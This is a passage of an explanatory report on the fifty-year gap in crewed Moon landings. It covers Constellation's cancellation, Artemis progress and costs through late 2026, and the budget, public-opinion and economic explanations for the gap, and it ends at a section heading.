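Michael Griffin, who had unveiled the First Lunar Outpost in 1992, became NASA's administrator in 2005. That September he announced a plan to land four people on the Moon in 2018, at a cost of $104 billion, and described it as "Apollo on steroids". The programme, Constellation, had four main vehicles. Orion was a capsule shaped like Apollo's but larger. Ares I, a rocket with a first stage based on the Shuttle's solid booster, would launch Orion and its crew. The much larger Ares V would launch the lunar lander, Altair, and a rocket stage. Orion would dock with Altair in Earth orbit, and the stage would send both to the Moon.

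Griffin chose Shuttle parts partly to save time and keep existing factories and workers. But the plan also depended on NASA to stop paying for the Shuttle in 2010 and for the station around 2016, and to spend the savings on Ares V and Altair. Constellation later received less money than the 2005 plan had assumed, and Ares I had technical problems. By 2009, Orion's first flight to the station had slipped from 2012 to 2015.

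### The Augustine committee of 2009

Obama took office in January 2009 and ordered a review of the whole human spaceflight programme. Norman Augustine again led the group, the Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, and Sally Ride was a member. Its report, *Seeking A Human Spaceflight Program Worthy Of A Great Nation* (2009), begins with the judgement that American human spaceflight was on "an unsustainable trajectory", because NASA was pursuing goals that did not match its resources.

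The committee thought engineers could solve the technical problems of Ares I, given time and money. An independent assessment put the first flight of Ares I and Orion in 2017, at least two years behind the official schedule. By then, the station they were meant to serve would be gone, since NASA planned to end it at the beginning of 2016. Keeping it going would use money that NASA needed for the Moon.

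The committee set out five main options. Two kept to Obama's proposed budget for 2010 and later years. The other three assumed that annual spending would rise to $3 billion above that plan by 2014 and then keep up with inflation.

| Option | Budget | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constellation as planned | As proposed | Ares V in the late 2020s; no money for a lander until well into the 2030s, if ever |
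| 2. Keep the station to 2020 and work towards the Moon | As proposed | A large rocket in the late 2020s; no landing within twenty years |
| 3. Constellation with more money | $3 billion a year more | Orion and Ares I in 2017; a lunar landing in the mid-2020s |
| 4. Moon first, with different rockets | $3 billion a year more | A lunar landing in the mid-2020s |
| 5. "Flexible path" | $3 billion a year more | Flights around the Moon and to asteroids from the early 2020s; a lunar landing later in the decade |

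The fifth option postponed landings so that NASA could explore beyond low Earth orbit before it could afford to develop a lander. Crews would first fly past the Moon and Mars or visit small asteroids, whose weak gravity makes arrival and departure easy.

On these figures, no choice of rocket could meet the 2020 landing date, because even an extra $3 billion a year would get people to the Moon about five years late. Jeff Greason, a member of the committee, remarked that even if somebody gave NASA the finished system for free, the agency would have to cancel it, because it could not afford to fly it on the same budget. Apollo had also ended because NASA could not afford to keep flying it.

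### Cancellation, and what survived

On 28 October 2009, a week after the committee published its report, NASA launched Ares I-X, a test rocket with a real solid booster and a dummy upper stage. It was the only flight of an Ares rocket. On 1 February 2010, Obama's budget proposed ending Constellation. NASA had spent about $9 billion on it, and the budget set aside another $2.5 billion to close it down.

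Members of Congress from both parties objected, particularly those whose states would lose jobs. In April Obama agreed to keep a simpler version of Orion as an escape craft for the station. In October Congress passed a law that required NASA to continue developing a capsule for deep space and to build a large new rocket. Orion therefore outlasted the programme it was designed for, and flew around the Moon with a crew sixteen years later.

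Air & Space Magazine's *Failure to Launch, Failure to Lead* describes both restarts as initiatives that the next president promptly cancelled. That description fits Constellation much better than the earlier plan, which Congress defunded while the president who proposed it was still in office.

### The two restarts compared

| | Space Exploration Initiative | Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | None; Bush opened the way to talks with the Soviet Union about cooperation in March 1990 | None close to a lunar landing; China had flown its first astronaut in 2003 |
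| A price at the start | Not in the speech; a leaked estimate of $400 billion appeared the same day | $12 billion for the first five years; $104 billion for the landing, announced twenty months later |
| Funds | $21 million authorised for studies | About $9 billion spent by 2010 |
| Hardware built | None | One test rocket and early versions of Orion |

The earlier case shows that a president's goal has little effect unless Congress funds it. Bush made speeches, set a date, met congressional leaders and asked for a small first payment, but Congress gave him almost nothing. A Mars landing by 2019 remained his administration's official goal for two and a half years, but NASA built none of the vehicles it required.

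Constellation had a more limited goal than the first plan, and unlike that plan it had approval from two Congresses and several years of real funding. Yet its schedule depended on future savings and budget increases that no president or Congress had guaranteed. Approval in 2005 and 2008 allowed engineers to work on it, but did not oblige anyone to provide the extra $3 billion a year that the committee thought necessary in 2009. Kennedy's goal also needed money from successive Congresses, and they supplied it through Apollo's most expensive years. Because the two Bushes had no equivalent of Kennedy's Soviet competitor to point to, their failures cannot show whether the same plans would have succeeded with one.

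## The return to the Moon under Artemis, 2010 to 2026

The third attempt to send people back to the Moon began with the law Congress passed in October 2010, while NASA was closing down Constellation. The resulting program took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA now plans a landing in 2028 and an inhabited base by 2033. In mid-November 2026, the next lander due to carry cargo for the base was still in a workshop in Pittsburgh.

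### From the law of 2010 to the first flight

Congress kept Orion, Constellation's capsule, and ordered a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). Congress told NASA to launch the first one by 2016, according to SpaceRef. NASA based the design on the Shuttle, with the same type of main engine and longer versions of its solid boosters. NASA had built a launch platform for Ares I in 2010 for $234 million, and by January 2020 it had spent $693 million adapting the platform for SLS.

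SLS flew years behind schedule even though it used familiar parts. Martin (2022), NASA's Inspector General and independent auditor, told Congress in *Keeping Our Sights on Mars Part 3* that the first launch had slipped from December 2017 to November 2020 and then to March 2022 or later. SLS first flew in November 2022, sending an uncrewed Orion around the Moon.

In March 2019 the Trump administration moved the planned landing from 2028 to 2024, and NASA soon named the programme Artemis. NASA still had no lander, and it offered companies a fixed price to develop their own and carry astronauts in them, rather than designing one itself. It wanted two competing companies but at first could afford only one. It signed with Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2021 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin in 2023, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. SpaceX is adapting the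 upper stage of its Starship rocket, and Blue Origin is building a smaller lander called Blue Moon.

### Artemis II, 1 to 10 April 2026

Artemis II carried three Americans, Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover and Christina Koch, and a Canadian, Jeremy Hansen. They spent the first day near the Earth checking the spacecraft. On the second, Orion's engine put them on a path that looped behind the Moon and back. NASA (2026) reports that they passed 4,067 miles (about 6,500 km) above the lunar surface on 6 April and came down in the Pacific four days later. At their farthest they were 252,756 miles (about 406,800 km) from Earth, a little beyond the record that Apollo 13's crew set in 1970. They went that far because they took a wide path around the Moon, not because Orion was more capable than Apollo. In 1968 Apollo 8 had entered and left a low lunar orbit, which is harder than looping around the Moon.

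The main purpose of Artemis II was to test whether Orion could keep people alive and bring them home. The crew used its life support in flight for the first time, tried the emergency equipment and spacesuits, and steered the capsule by hand. Orion also had to survive re-entry at about 25,000 miles an hour (40,000 km/h), which was a concern because its heat shield had worn away in unexpected places on the uncrewed flight of 2022. NASA says the re-entry systems worked as designed.

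The flight showed that SLS and Orion can take a crew past the Moon and home again. The crew did not dock with another craft, enter lunar orbit, or use a lander or a suit for walking on the Moon, all of which a landing requires. NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said after the flight that "this time, we returned to stay", which President George H. W. Bush had also promised in 1989. Staying depends mostly on equipment that has not yet flown.

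### What Artemis costs

NASA has no official cost estimate for Artemis as a whole. It never classed Artemis as a formal programme, so its rules did not require one. Martin's office added up the costs of the parts and projected spending of $93 billion between fiscal years 2012 and 2025.

His office also put the cost of each of the first four launches at $4.1 billion. *Key Challenges Facing NASA's Artemis Campaign* (Scott, 2024) raised this to at least $4.2 billion. The figure covers building and launching one SLS and one Orion, including labour, facilities and overheads. It excludes the lander and the $42 billion NASA had already spent developing the rocket, capsule and ground equipment. Spreading that development cost over the four flights would add $10.5 billion to each.

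More frequent flights would lower the average cost per flight, as with the Shuttle, but NASA throws away almost everything except the capsule each time, which limits the saving. NASA hoped that a new contract would halve the price of an SLS rocket, from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion, but Scott's office expected the price to stay above $2 billion. NASA had been counting partly on sales to other customers, but those it approached had found cheaper rockets. Martin warned in 2022 that such an expensive single-use rocket would "inhibit if not derail" long-term exploration of the Moon and Mars.

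The landers add to these costs. *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, from NASA's Office of Inspector General, reports that NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to them since 2019 and expects to spend over $18 billion by the end of fiscal year 2030. The contract prices have risen little, by 6 per cent for SpaceX and less than 1 per cent for Blue Origin.

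Other Artemis contracts did much worse. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examines four systems that NASA decided this year to cancel or put to other uses: a more powerful upper stage for SLS, an adapter for that stage, a second launch platform, and a living module for Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit. Their combined contract value rose from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, with the launch platform alone rising from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. For most of the work on the four systems, NASA had agreed to pay the contractors' costs plus a fee.

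Fixed prices have limits, however. NASA also agreed a fixed price for the Gateway module, but dropped it in 2024 because the arrangement was hard to manage while the design was still changing. SpaceX's fixed price has protected NASA from most of the cost of delay, but it has not prevented the delay.

### How the landing date moved

| When NASA held the plan | Planned date of the first landing |
|---|---|
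| Before 2019 | 2028 |
| 2019 | 2024 |
| 2023 | 2025 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| Start of 2026 | June 2027 |
| Since February 2026 | 2028 |

The landing is four years behind the 2024 date promised in 2019, but on schedule under the plan that promise replaced. The 2024 date was based on little engineering, and in January 2022 Martin told Congress to expect a landing in 2026 at the earliest, which was also too optimistic.

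Under its 2021 contract, the Gateway module was to be ready for launch in November 2024, although several of NASA's own analyses put the chance of that below 1 per cent. Two years later, when the date had moved to October 2025, an independent review board put the chance at zero. The Inspector General's office blames the unrealistic dates on pressure to fit the schedule for Artemis landings.

The latest change had better reasons. According to The Journal of Space Commerce, SpaceX had privately told NASA by autumn 2025 that its lander could not carry a crew to the surface in June 2027. On 25 February 2026, an independent safety panel warned that the planned landing mission, Artemis III, would attempt too many things for the first time. Two days later, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed Artemis III to a test flight near Earth and moved the landing to Artemis IV.

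The new date also suits the political calendar. At an event called Ignition in March, Isaacman said NASA would return to the Moon before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (WDBO, *NASA aims to establish a permanent inhabited lunar base by 2033*). A delay of just over a year would push the landing past that deadline.

### The plan as it stands in December 2026

In an update of 23 October, NASA (2026) described Artemis III as a 14-day flight in Earth orbit in 2027. Blue Origin will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon lander. SLS will then launch four astronauts in Orion, which will dock with Blue Moon. After SpaceX launches a test version of Starship, Orion will leave Blue Moon and dock with Starship. The flight resembles Apollo 9 but will test less. Apollo 9's astronauts flew their lander, whereas, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Starship po 15. locie. Co dalej z wielką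 rakietą SpaceX?*, the Artemis III crew will not even board Starship.

For the landing in 2028, NASA is preparing two routes and has not chosen between them:

- **Starship** will take on propellant in Earth orbit, meet Orion there and carry it towards the Moon.
- **Blue Moon** will travel separately, pushed out of Earth orbit by extra rocket stages, and meet Orion in orbit around the Moon.

On either route, astronauts will then land near the south pole. For the first moonwalks, they will wear a new suit about half as heavy as the one intended for longer missions. If a lander fails badly in space or on the surface, NASA will have no way to rescue the crew.

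Keeping two landers in the programme protects it against the failure of one company, but a delay in SLS, Orion or the suits could still push back the 2028 date, because a mission with either lander needs all three.

NASA has also replaced Gateway with a base on the surface. The figures in FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* show how fast the plan is meant to grow:

| Phase | Dates | Launches | Landings | Cargo landed |
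|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build, test and learn | To 2029 | 25 | 21 | 4 tonnes |
| 2. Early infrastructure | 2029 to 2032 | 27 | 24 | 60 tonnes |
| 3. Sustained human presence | From 2032 | 29 | 26 | 150 tonnes |

The number of landings hardly changes between phases, but the average cargo per landing would rise from about 190 kg in the first phase to 2.5 tonnes in the second and 5.8 tonnes in the third. The base therefore depends on much larger cargo landers coming into regular use within about three years. Success with the small landers of the first phase would not show whether the larger ones will be ready in time.

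Partner countries would supply some main pieces, including a pressurised rover from Japan and living quarters from Italy. NASA wants at least one crewed landing a year. KSMU's *Astro Brief* (2026), a public-radio programme, describes a goal of one every six months after Artemis V, using reusable commercial vehicles. Those vehicles would affect the cost more than any saving on SLS.

NASA has already committed some money. In November it raised the ceiling on its existing contract for cargo landings from $2.6 billion to $4.2 billion and set up a second contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though it doesn't have to order that much. It also gave Blue Origin $94 million towards delivering a nuclear-powered rover, which is due to launch in late 2028 and will drill for ice near the Moon's south pole.

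### Landers and rockets at the end of 2026

On 26 May NASA announced three cargo missions to begin the base, all to launch by the end of the year. Blue Origin was to fly the first in the autumn with a cargo version of Blue Moon. Two days later, the company's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on its only launch pad. New Glenn's upper stage had already failed in April (*Il New Glenn di Blue Origin non tornerà a volare prima del 2027*, 2026). Blue Origin had hoped for as many as twelve launches in 2026, but now expects the rocket to fly again in January 2027 at the earliest, according to Engadget's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026). Blue Moon needs New Glenn, so the first cargo mission will miss its date, and any further trouble with the rocket would also threaten Artemis III.

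The second mission has moved up to take its place. Griffin, a lander built in Pittsburgh, passed its acceptance tests in October and will fly on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy. Townhall's *Pittsburgh's Moon Shot* (2026) reported that technicians were still finishing the lander in mid-November, before shipping it to Florida. The same company's previous lander began leaking propellant hours after launch in January 2024 and never reached the Moon's surface. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) still listed Griffin for late 2026 and put four more commercial landers in 2027, which suggests that the third of NASA's cargo missions has slipped too.

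SpaceX has made more progress. Starship's fifteenth test flight began on 13 November and lasted 22 and a half hours. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that it ended when mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning upper stage, a first for the programme. The booster was also meant to return to the tower but could not, and came down in the sea. This was only the second Starship flight to reach orbit, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Vesmírná loď Starship se vrátila na Zemi, přistála do záchytných ramen*, and the heat shield still needs work before SpaceX can reuse it fully.

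Catching the upper stage should eventually make Starship cheaper to fly, but to reach the Moon, the ship must also refuel in Earth orbit. It uses most of its propellant getting there, so SpaceX must launch a series of tankers to refill it. According to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026), spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of extremely cold methane and oxygen between two ships. SpaceX has only pumped a few tonnes of oxygen from one tank to another inside a single Starship.

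SpaceX hopes to try a transfer between two ships early in 2027 and to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon by the end of that year. Its contract requires the uncrewed landing before any astronauts land. This schedule leaves 2028 for fixing any problems. At the start of December, SpaceX had not announced a date for the next Starship flight.

### China's landing and the dates for Mars

China's human spaceflight agency announced in 2023 that it would land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. It plans to launch the crew and the lander on separate rockets and join them in lunar orbit. Isaacman said in October that the race would be "much closer than it ever needed to be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts*. Artemis therefore has a competitor with a similar deadline, which neither of the Bush programmes had. If NASA slips by two years and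 China stays on schedule, China will land astronauts before NASA returns to the Moon.

Isaacman compares his schedule to the nine months between Apollo 7 and Apollo 11. By October 1968, however, the Saturn V had flown twice and the lunar module had flown once without a crew, which neither Artemis lander has done.

Nobody has a firm date for a crewed Mars mission. In its statements of April and October, NASA described the Moon as preparation for the first one but gave no year. Scott thought the Moon and Mars effort could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Musk said in 2017 that SpaceX would send its first crews to Mars in 2024. In February 2026 he wrote that the company would build a city on the Moon first and begin one on Mars in about five to seven years, or between 2031 and 2033. His Mars ship depends on the same untried refuelling as his lunar lander. The plan has no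 customer, although NASA did order a communications network for Mars from Blue Origin in September.

### What would count as staying

Most of the events planned up to 2028 have close counterparts in Apollo:

| Event | Planned date | Apollo counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Crew travels around the Moon | Done, April 2026 | Apollo 8, December 1968 |
| Crew tests landers near the Earth | 2027 | Apollo 9, March 1969 |
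| Crew lands | 2028 | Apollo 11, July 1969 |
| Crews land at least once a year | After 2028 | Six landings, 1969 to 1972 |
| Crews live in a base | By 2033 | None |

The landing in 2028 would demonstrate new machines at a more difficult site and restore a capability the United States had in 1969. Several landings in a row would not prove much more, since Apollo made six and then stopped. At one landing a year from 2028, Artemis would make its sixth in 2033.

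With a sustained presence, crews would stay on the Moon for weeks or months, compared with three days at most during Apollo. They would live in quarters left by earlier missions, and cargo would arrive on a regular schedule whether or not a crew was there. Reusing a lander would be another good sign, because it would mean the price of going back had started to fall.

The budget may give the earliest sign of whether Artemis will last or stall. NASA had stopped buying Saturn Vs before the last Apollo missions flew. For Artemis, the comparable signs are whether NASA buys rockets, landers and supplies for use after the first landing, and whether Congress keeps paying for them under the next president.

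## Political and economic explanations for the fifty-year gap

The gap has three common explanations. One is that the United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union and had no reason to continue after it won. Another is that most Americans never wanted to pay for the flights. The third is that nobody could earn money from people on the Moon, so no company took over when the government stopped. NASA's budget provides a test of all three, because each implies a different time for funding to fall and different conditions that could have restored it.

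### NASA's budget since the 1960s

NASA's share of federal spending fell by more than nine-tenths between 1966 and 2026:

| Year | Share of all federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1976 | Just under 1% |
| 1986 | 0.75% |
| 1992 | 1.01% |
| 2013 | About 0.5% |
| 2026 | 0.36% |

The first two figures come from Ballotpedia's *Is NASA's budget less than 2 percent of the federal budget?*, the next four from the Wikipedia copy Knowledge (XXG), and the last from The Planetary Society.

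NASA's budget fell much less in real terms than as a share of federal spending. Seibert (2025) puts the inflation-adjusted budget at more than $67 billion a year at its peak in the mid-1960s and about $41 billion in 1969. Congress appropriated $24.4 billion for 2026, a little over a third of the peak. The Planetary Society describes the inflation-adjusted budget since Apollo as relatively steady. NASA's share continued to shrink mainly because the rest of federal spending grew, especially legally required spending on pensions and medical care.

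Logsdon therefore prefers to measure NASA's share of spending on the civilian programmes that Congress funds year by year. That share was 19 per cent in 1966, just over 8 per cent in 1969 and about 6 per cent in 1973. It stayed between 4 and 6 per cent from 1977 to 2002, and was between 3 and 4 per cent in the years up to 2014. On both measures, most of the fall came within ten years of the peak.

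### The race with the Soviet Union

In Logsdon's account, Kennedy chose the Moon for reasons of foreign policy and paid little attention to polls, while Nixon saw no comparable reason to continue. A recording of a November 1962 White House meeting supports the claim about Kennedy. He told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that everything the agency did should help it reach the Moon before the Russians, and that the expense otherwise made no sense because "I am not that interested in space". Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, quotes the tape as proof that Kennedy would never have committed to Apollo without the Cold War.

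The Moon suited this purpose well. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, it was a goal everyone could understand and that seemed reachable within ten years. It also required much larger rockets than either country had, so the Soviet lead in rocketry would matter little. None of these advantages depended on what astronauts might do there.

The economic historian Alexander MacDonald (2017) makes a more general version of the argument in *The Long Space Age*. In his model, which Salter (2017) summarises in a review of the book, two powerful countries compete for allies. Other countries want to join the stronger one but cannot easily tell which it is. A successful space programme helps them decide because it is expensive and very hard to fake. If this is right, a first landing provides most of the benefit, and other governments would have learned almost nothing new about American strength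 from a seventh.

Budget cuts began before the United States won the Moon race, which is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, that the government cut funding because it had won. Spending on the race peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, according to The Planetary Society's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise and Fall) of Planetary Exploration Funding*. NASA spent $5.9 billion that year and $4.3 billion in 1969, according to OpenTheBooks, which tracks government spending. Some decline was normal, since NASA had by then paid for most of Apollo's development and hardware. But a new project could have used the money, and President Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for one between 1966 and 1968.

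Heppenheimer argues in *The Space Shuttle Decision* that exploration stalled because the fear behind Apollo faded before the race ended. By 1968 the Berlin crisis was over and communism had made no major territorial gain for nearly twenty years. Americans were more concerned with the war in Vietnam, civil rights and poverty. The Task Force on Space said in January 1969 that Apollo had begun in a "crisis of confidence" and that the situation had since "changed radically". It still believed the Soviet Union was preparing to send people to the Moon, but it thought NASA could compete on its existing budget and did not need to copy Soviet goals.

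The Soviet Union had a Moon rocket, the N1, which was about as tall as the Saturn V. All four of its test launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972. The second wrecked a launch pad less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off. Soviet leaders stopped work on the rocket in 1974 and concentrated on space stations in low Earth orbit.

Two very different governments gave up on the Moon within a few years of the first landing, and neither returned for decades, which fits the race explanation fairly well. But the N1's failures would have been a good reason to stop in any case, and the Soviet Union kept testing it for more than three years after losing the race. NASA announced the end of Saturn V production in January 1970, while the N1 programme was still active. For the United States, then, being first was enough reason to cut back, even before its rival withdrew.

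China plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030, but NASA's budget has not risen sharply, which suggests that a rival is not enough to restore Apollo's level of support. Figures from the Congressional Research Service (2026) show that the White House requested only $18.8 billion for 2026 and that Congress appropriated 30 per cent more, still slightly less than the regular budget for 2025. A separate 2025 law added about $10 billion over several years, of which about $4 billion counts towards 2026.

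Rivalry may have had more influence on how the White House wanted to divide the money. For 2027 it again requested $18.8 billion for NASA, with 9 per cent more for exploration and 46 per cent less for science. But China cannot have prompted the return to the Moon, because Congress ordered the new rocket in 2010, thirteen years before China announced its landing date.

A rival does not automatically produce a budget like Apollo's. In 1961 American leaders feared that other countries would think the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. A Chinese Moon landing would be less of a shock, because the United States did the same thing in 1969. The race with the Soviet Union explains why the government spent so much in the 1960s and why it didn't keep doing so. It doesn't explain why NASA ran no smaller programme of lunar flights afterwards, or why it kept sending people into low Earth orbit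 after the race was over.

### Whether the public wanted to pay

Launius, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution, collected polls from the 1960s and found that NASA never had the popular support that people at the agency often told him it enjoyed then. They said all would be well if that support returned. Throughout the decade, 45 to 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, at the time of the first landing, when 53 per cent did.

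The polls in the table asked different questions, so small differences between them mean little. The 1961 figures are from Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, those for 1964 and 1970 from an essay in The New Atlantis, and those for 1969 and 1979 to 1999 from Gallup. The latest is from an Ipsos poll reported in Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?*

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
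|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Would you spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33% | 58% |
| 1964 | Should the US go all out to beat the Russians there? | 26% | 66% |
| July 1969 | Should the US set aside money for a Mars landing? | 39% | 53% |
| April 1970 | Was the Moon landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% |
| 1979 | Do the space programme's benefits justify its costs? | 41% | 53% |
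| 1994 | The same | 47% | 47% |
| 1999 | The same | 55% | 40% |
| April 2026 | Are the benefits of sending people into space worth the costs? | 62% | 34% |

NASA has usually had good ratings, but most Americans preferred to spend the money on other things. In 1965 the polling firm Harris asked people to choose between the space programme and a series of other uses for its $4 billion a year, and each alternative won with 51 to 58 per cent. In the same year, only 4 per cent named reaching the Moon before Russia as one of their top three priorities for the government.

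Some opponents also thought the spending was morally wrong. On the eve of Apollo 11's launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a march to Cape Canaveral and told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that the money should feed and house the poor. By 1975, 60 per cent of Americans said the country was spending too much on space exploration and 8 per cent said too little, according to Demo Memo's *(Only) 23% Want to Spend More on Space Exploration* (2019).

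This explanation is hard to accept because Apollo was just as unpopular when Congress agreed to fund it. In the 1961 poll, only a third of the public was willing to spend the proposed $225 per American. Launius reports that the proportion who wanted to cut space spending rose from a third in the summer of 1965 to 40 per cent about three and a half years later. That change is modest compared with the fall in NASA's share of the federal budget, which almost halved between 1966 and 1969.

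NASA's share of the federal budget shrank by more than half between roughly 1973 and 2021, even as public opinion of space spending improved. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the share of people who thought the country spent too much on space fell from 59 per cent in 1973 to 24 per cent in 2021. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 64 per cent thought the benefits justified the costs.

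Few people seem to have known how much money NASA received. In 1997 the average guess was 20 per cent of the federal budget, which Launius calculates would have been $328 billion that year. The true figure was below 1 per cent. This weakens a possibility The New Atlantis raises, that opposition lowered NASA's budget and people then objected less because they knew the agency was getting less.

Poll answers also depend heavily on whether the question mentions money. Edwards-Levy notes that in a 2003 poll, support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question included the words "spending billions of dollars". In 2019, 71 per cent favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon, but when the same poll asked about giving NASA an extra $1.6 billion to do it by 2024, 52 per cent thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. Most of the 1960s polls mentioned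 the cost, which may make Apollo look less popular than it would have seemed in everyday conversation. But advocates of a lunar base needed support for the spending as well as the idea.

Very few people have strong views on space exploration. The National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014) estimates that since the early 1980s, between 5 and 9 per cent of Americans have been both very interested in it and well informed about it. On subjects like this, officials and specialists usually decide policy among themselves. After further work on the polls, Launius (2017), in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, similarly concluded that public support had mattered less than most writers claimed. A small group supports NASA's activities, another small group opposes them, and a larger group accepts whatever is already happening.

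Public opinion therefore played a limited part in the gap. It didn't prevent Kennedy from starting Apollo, because he had a reason to spend the money and Congress agreed with him. Nixon had no such reason, and few voters punished him for stopping. The Soviet Union also gave up on sending people to the Moon, although its leaders didn't have to win elections, so public reluctance to pay can't fully explain what happened in both countries.

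### Why satellites continued and lunar flights did not

The Task Force on Space made the economic argument six months before the first landing. It thought that communications satellites already seemed to pay for themselves, but that a human being could not yet be said to "pay his way" in space. Putting people in orbit and keeping them alive was extremely expensive, and engineers on Earth were already replacing people with computers and remote control.

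A communications satellite relays radio signals between places that may be thousands of miles apart. In the 1960s telephone companies and broadcasters already had customers who would pay for this, since the main alternative for calls across an ocean was a seabed cable. The telephone company AT&T paid NASA to launch its experimental Telstar satellite in 1962, and the first commercial communications satellite, Early Bird, followed in 1965. Satellite owners could estimate how many calls or broadcasts their satellites would carry and decide whether another launch was worth the price.

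Satellite communications never had a gap like the one after Apollo 17, even when companies failed. Iridium, which sold satellite telephone calls, went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after starting its service. But its satellites still worked and some customers still wanted to make calls, so new owners bought the system cheaply and kept it running. When President Reagan ended the Shuttle's commercial satellite launches after the Challenger accident, satellite owners could use other rockets because their business had never needed astronauts.

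Nobody had a comparable reason to pay for a seventh lunar landing. The landings produced scientific knowledge, rock samples and prestige, and only governments would pay for these at Apollo's prices. When the American government stopped paying, no other customer took its place. This is why people who expect AI progress to continue often point to the companies and individuals who already pay for AI.

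Regular use seems to matter more than profit in keeping space programs funded, and the customer can be a government. Governments have paid to replace weather and GPS satellites for decades because people use them every day. When a satellite fails, it interrupts a service and users complain, whereas cancelling a Moon landing interrupted nothing that the public relied on.

The economic explanation doesn't explain the timing, because lunar flights were just as unprofitable in 1961 as in 1972. Nor does it explain why crewed flight continued in low Earth orbit, where governments have paid nearly all the bills. It better explains why the gap lasted so long. Presidents lost interest in many kinds of space project after 1972, but projects with other customers could survive without presidential support.

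Cheaper rockets have done little to change this so far. The New Atlantis credits private companies with cutting the cost of a launch to a twentieth of the Shuttle's. But it found that most private work in space still consisted of launching and servicing satellites, and that space tourism, manufacturing in orbit and asteroid mining were not yet commercially viable. NASA is a customer of both companies building Artemis landers. If high launch prices had been the only obstacle, more private demand for crewed lunar flights should have appeared by now, though prices may still be too high even after falling so far.

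MacDonald's research casts doubt on the idea that exploration needs a profit. He traces American space exploration back to nineteenth-century astronomical observatories. According to Salter's review, private sources provided 96.6 per cent of the money spent on observatories in the United States between 1820 and 1940. At first, communities raised the money by subscription, and later most of it came from rich donors. The Lick Observatory in California cost the equivalent of $188 million after adjusting for prices. The same share of the economy in 2015 would have been more than $1.5 billion.

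None of these donors expected to make money from astronomy. Some gave out of curiosity, which MacDonald calls intrinsic motivation, and others gave to show their wealth or their city's importance. In Planetary Radio (2026), he describes Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's spending on space companies as a return to this older pattern. He sees the decades when governments paid for almost everything as the exception.

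James Lick paid for the Lick Observatory without expecting a profit, so private money does not go only where there is profit. His example is weaker evidence about the Moon, because Apollo cost well over a hundred times the modern equivalent of what the observatory cost. Donors could also pay for an observatory once and leave astronomers to use it for decades at modest cost, whereas a lunar programme has to pay for another rocket for every crew. Until very recently, no private fortune could have paid for repeated landings, whatever its owner's motives.

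### Whether the money spent since Apollo could have paid for a base

NASA has had a large budget for more than fifty years, and the total might have been enough for a permanent lunar base. This is an objection to the claim that the agency lacked money.

A rough calculation supports this. The Planetary Society's *NASA's disastrous 2026 budget proposal in seven charts* found that the $18.8 billion the White House proposed for 2026 would have been NASA's smallest budget since 1961, after inflation. Every budget from 1973 to 2025 must therefore have been larger in today's money, so those 53 budgets total at least $1 trillion, or four times the cost of Apollo. NASA generally spends about half its budget on human spaceflight, which suggests it spent at least $500 billion on human spaceflight in those years.

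NASA's 1989 estimate for establishing a lunar outpost was somewhat more than $200 billion in today's money. At that cost, the United States could have built one. But enlarging the outpost and running it until 2025 would have raised the total to more than $600 billion, leaving little or nothing in the human spaceflight budget for the Shuttle and the space stations. NASA's estimate included large reserves and might have been too high, but the Shuttle's record gives little reason to expect that a base would have cost much less than planned.

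NASA also received its money yearly and could not save it up. Building a new rocket, a lander and living quarters requires several years of unusually high spending, as Apollo did in the mid-1960s. With a steady budget, NASA could pay for this only by ending something else. In 1990 Norman Augustine's first committee recommended real growth of about 10 per cent a year, which would have brought NASA's budget to nearly $40 billion in 2000, in that year's dollars. NASA received $13.6 billion, according to Logsdon.

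Crewed spaceflight is also expensive even without missions to new destinations. In 1969 the Task Force on Space estimated that keeping the ability to fly people would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion a year, when NASA's whole budget was about $4 billion. After 1972 most of this kind of spending went to the Shuttle, and later a large part went to the space station. Logsdon compares the two programmes to mortgages, because NASA had to pay for them every year before it could consider anything else.

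The objection is right that the total was large enough to build a base, but NASA probably could not have built and run one alongside the Shuttle and the station. To pay for a Moon base, a president and Congress would have had to give up at least one of those programmes, and perhaps accept several years with no Americans in space. George W. Bush's 2004 plan depended on retiring the Shuttle to fund a lunar programme, but Obama proposed cancelling that programme before the Shuttle stopped flying in 2011.

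## Technical and institutional explanations for the fifty-year gap

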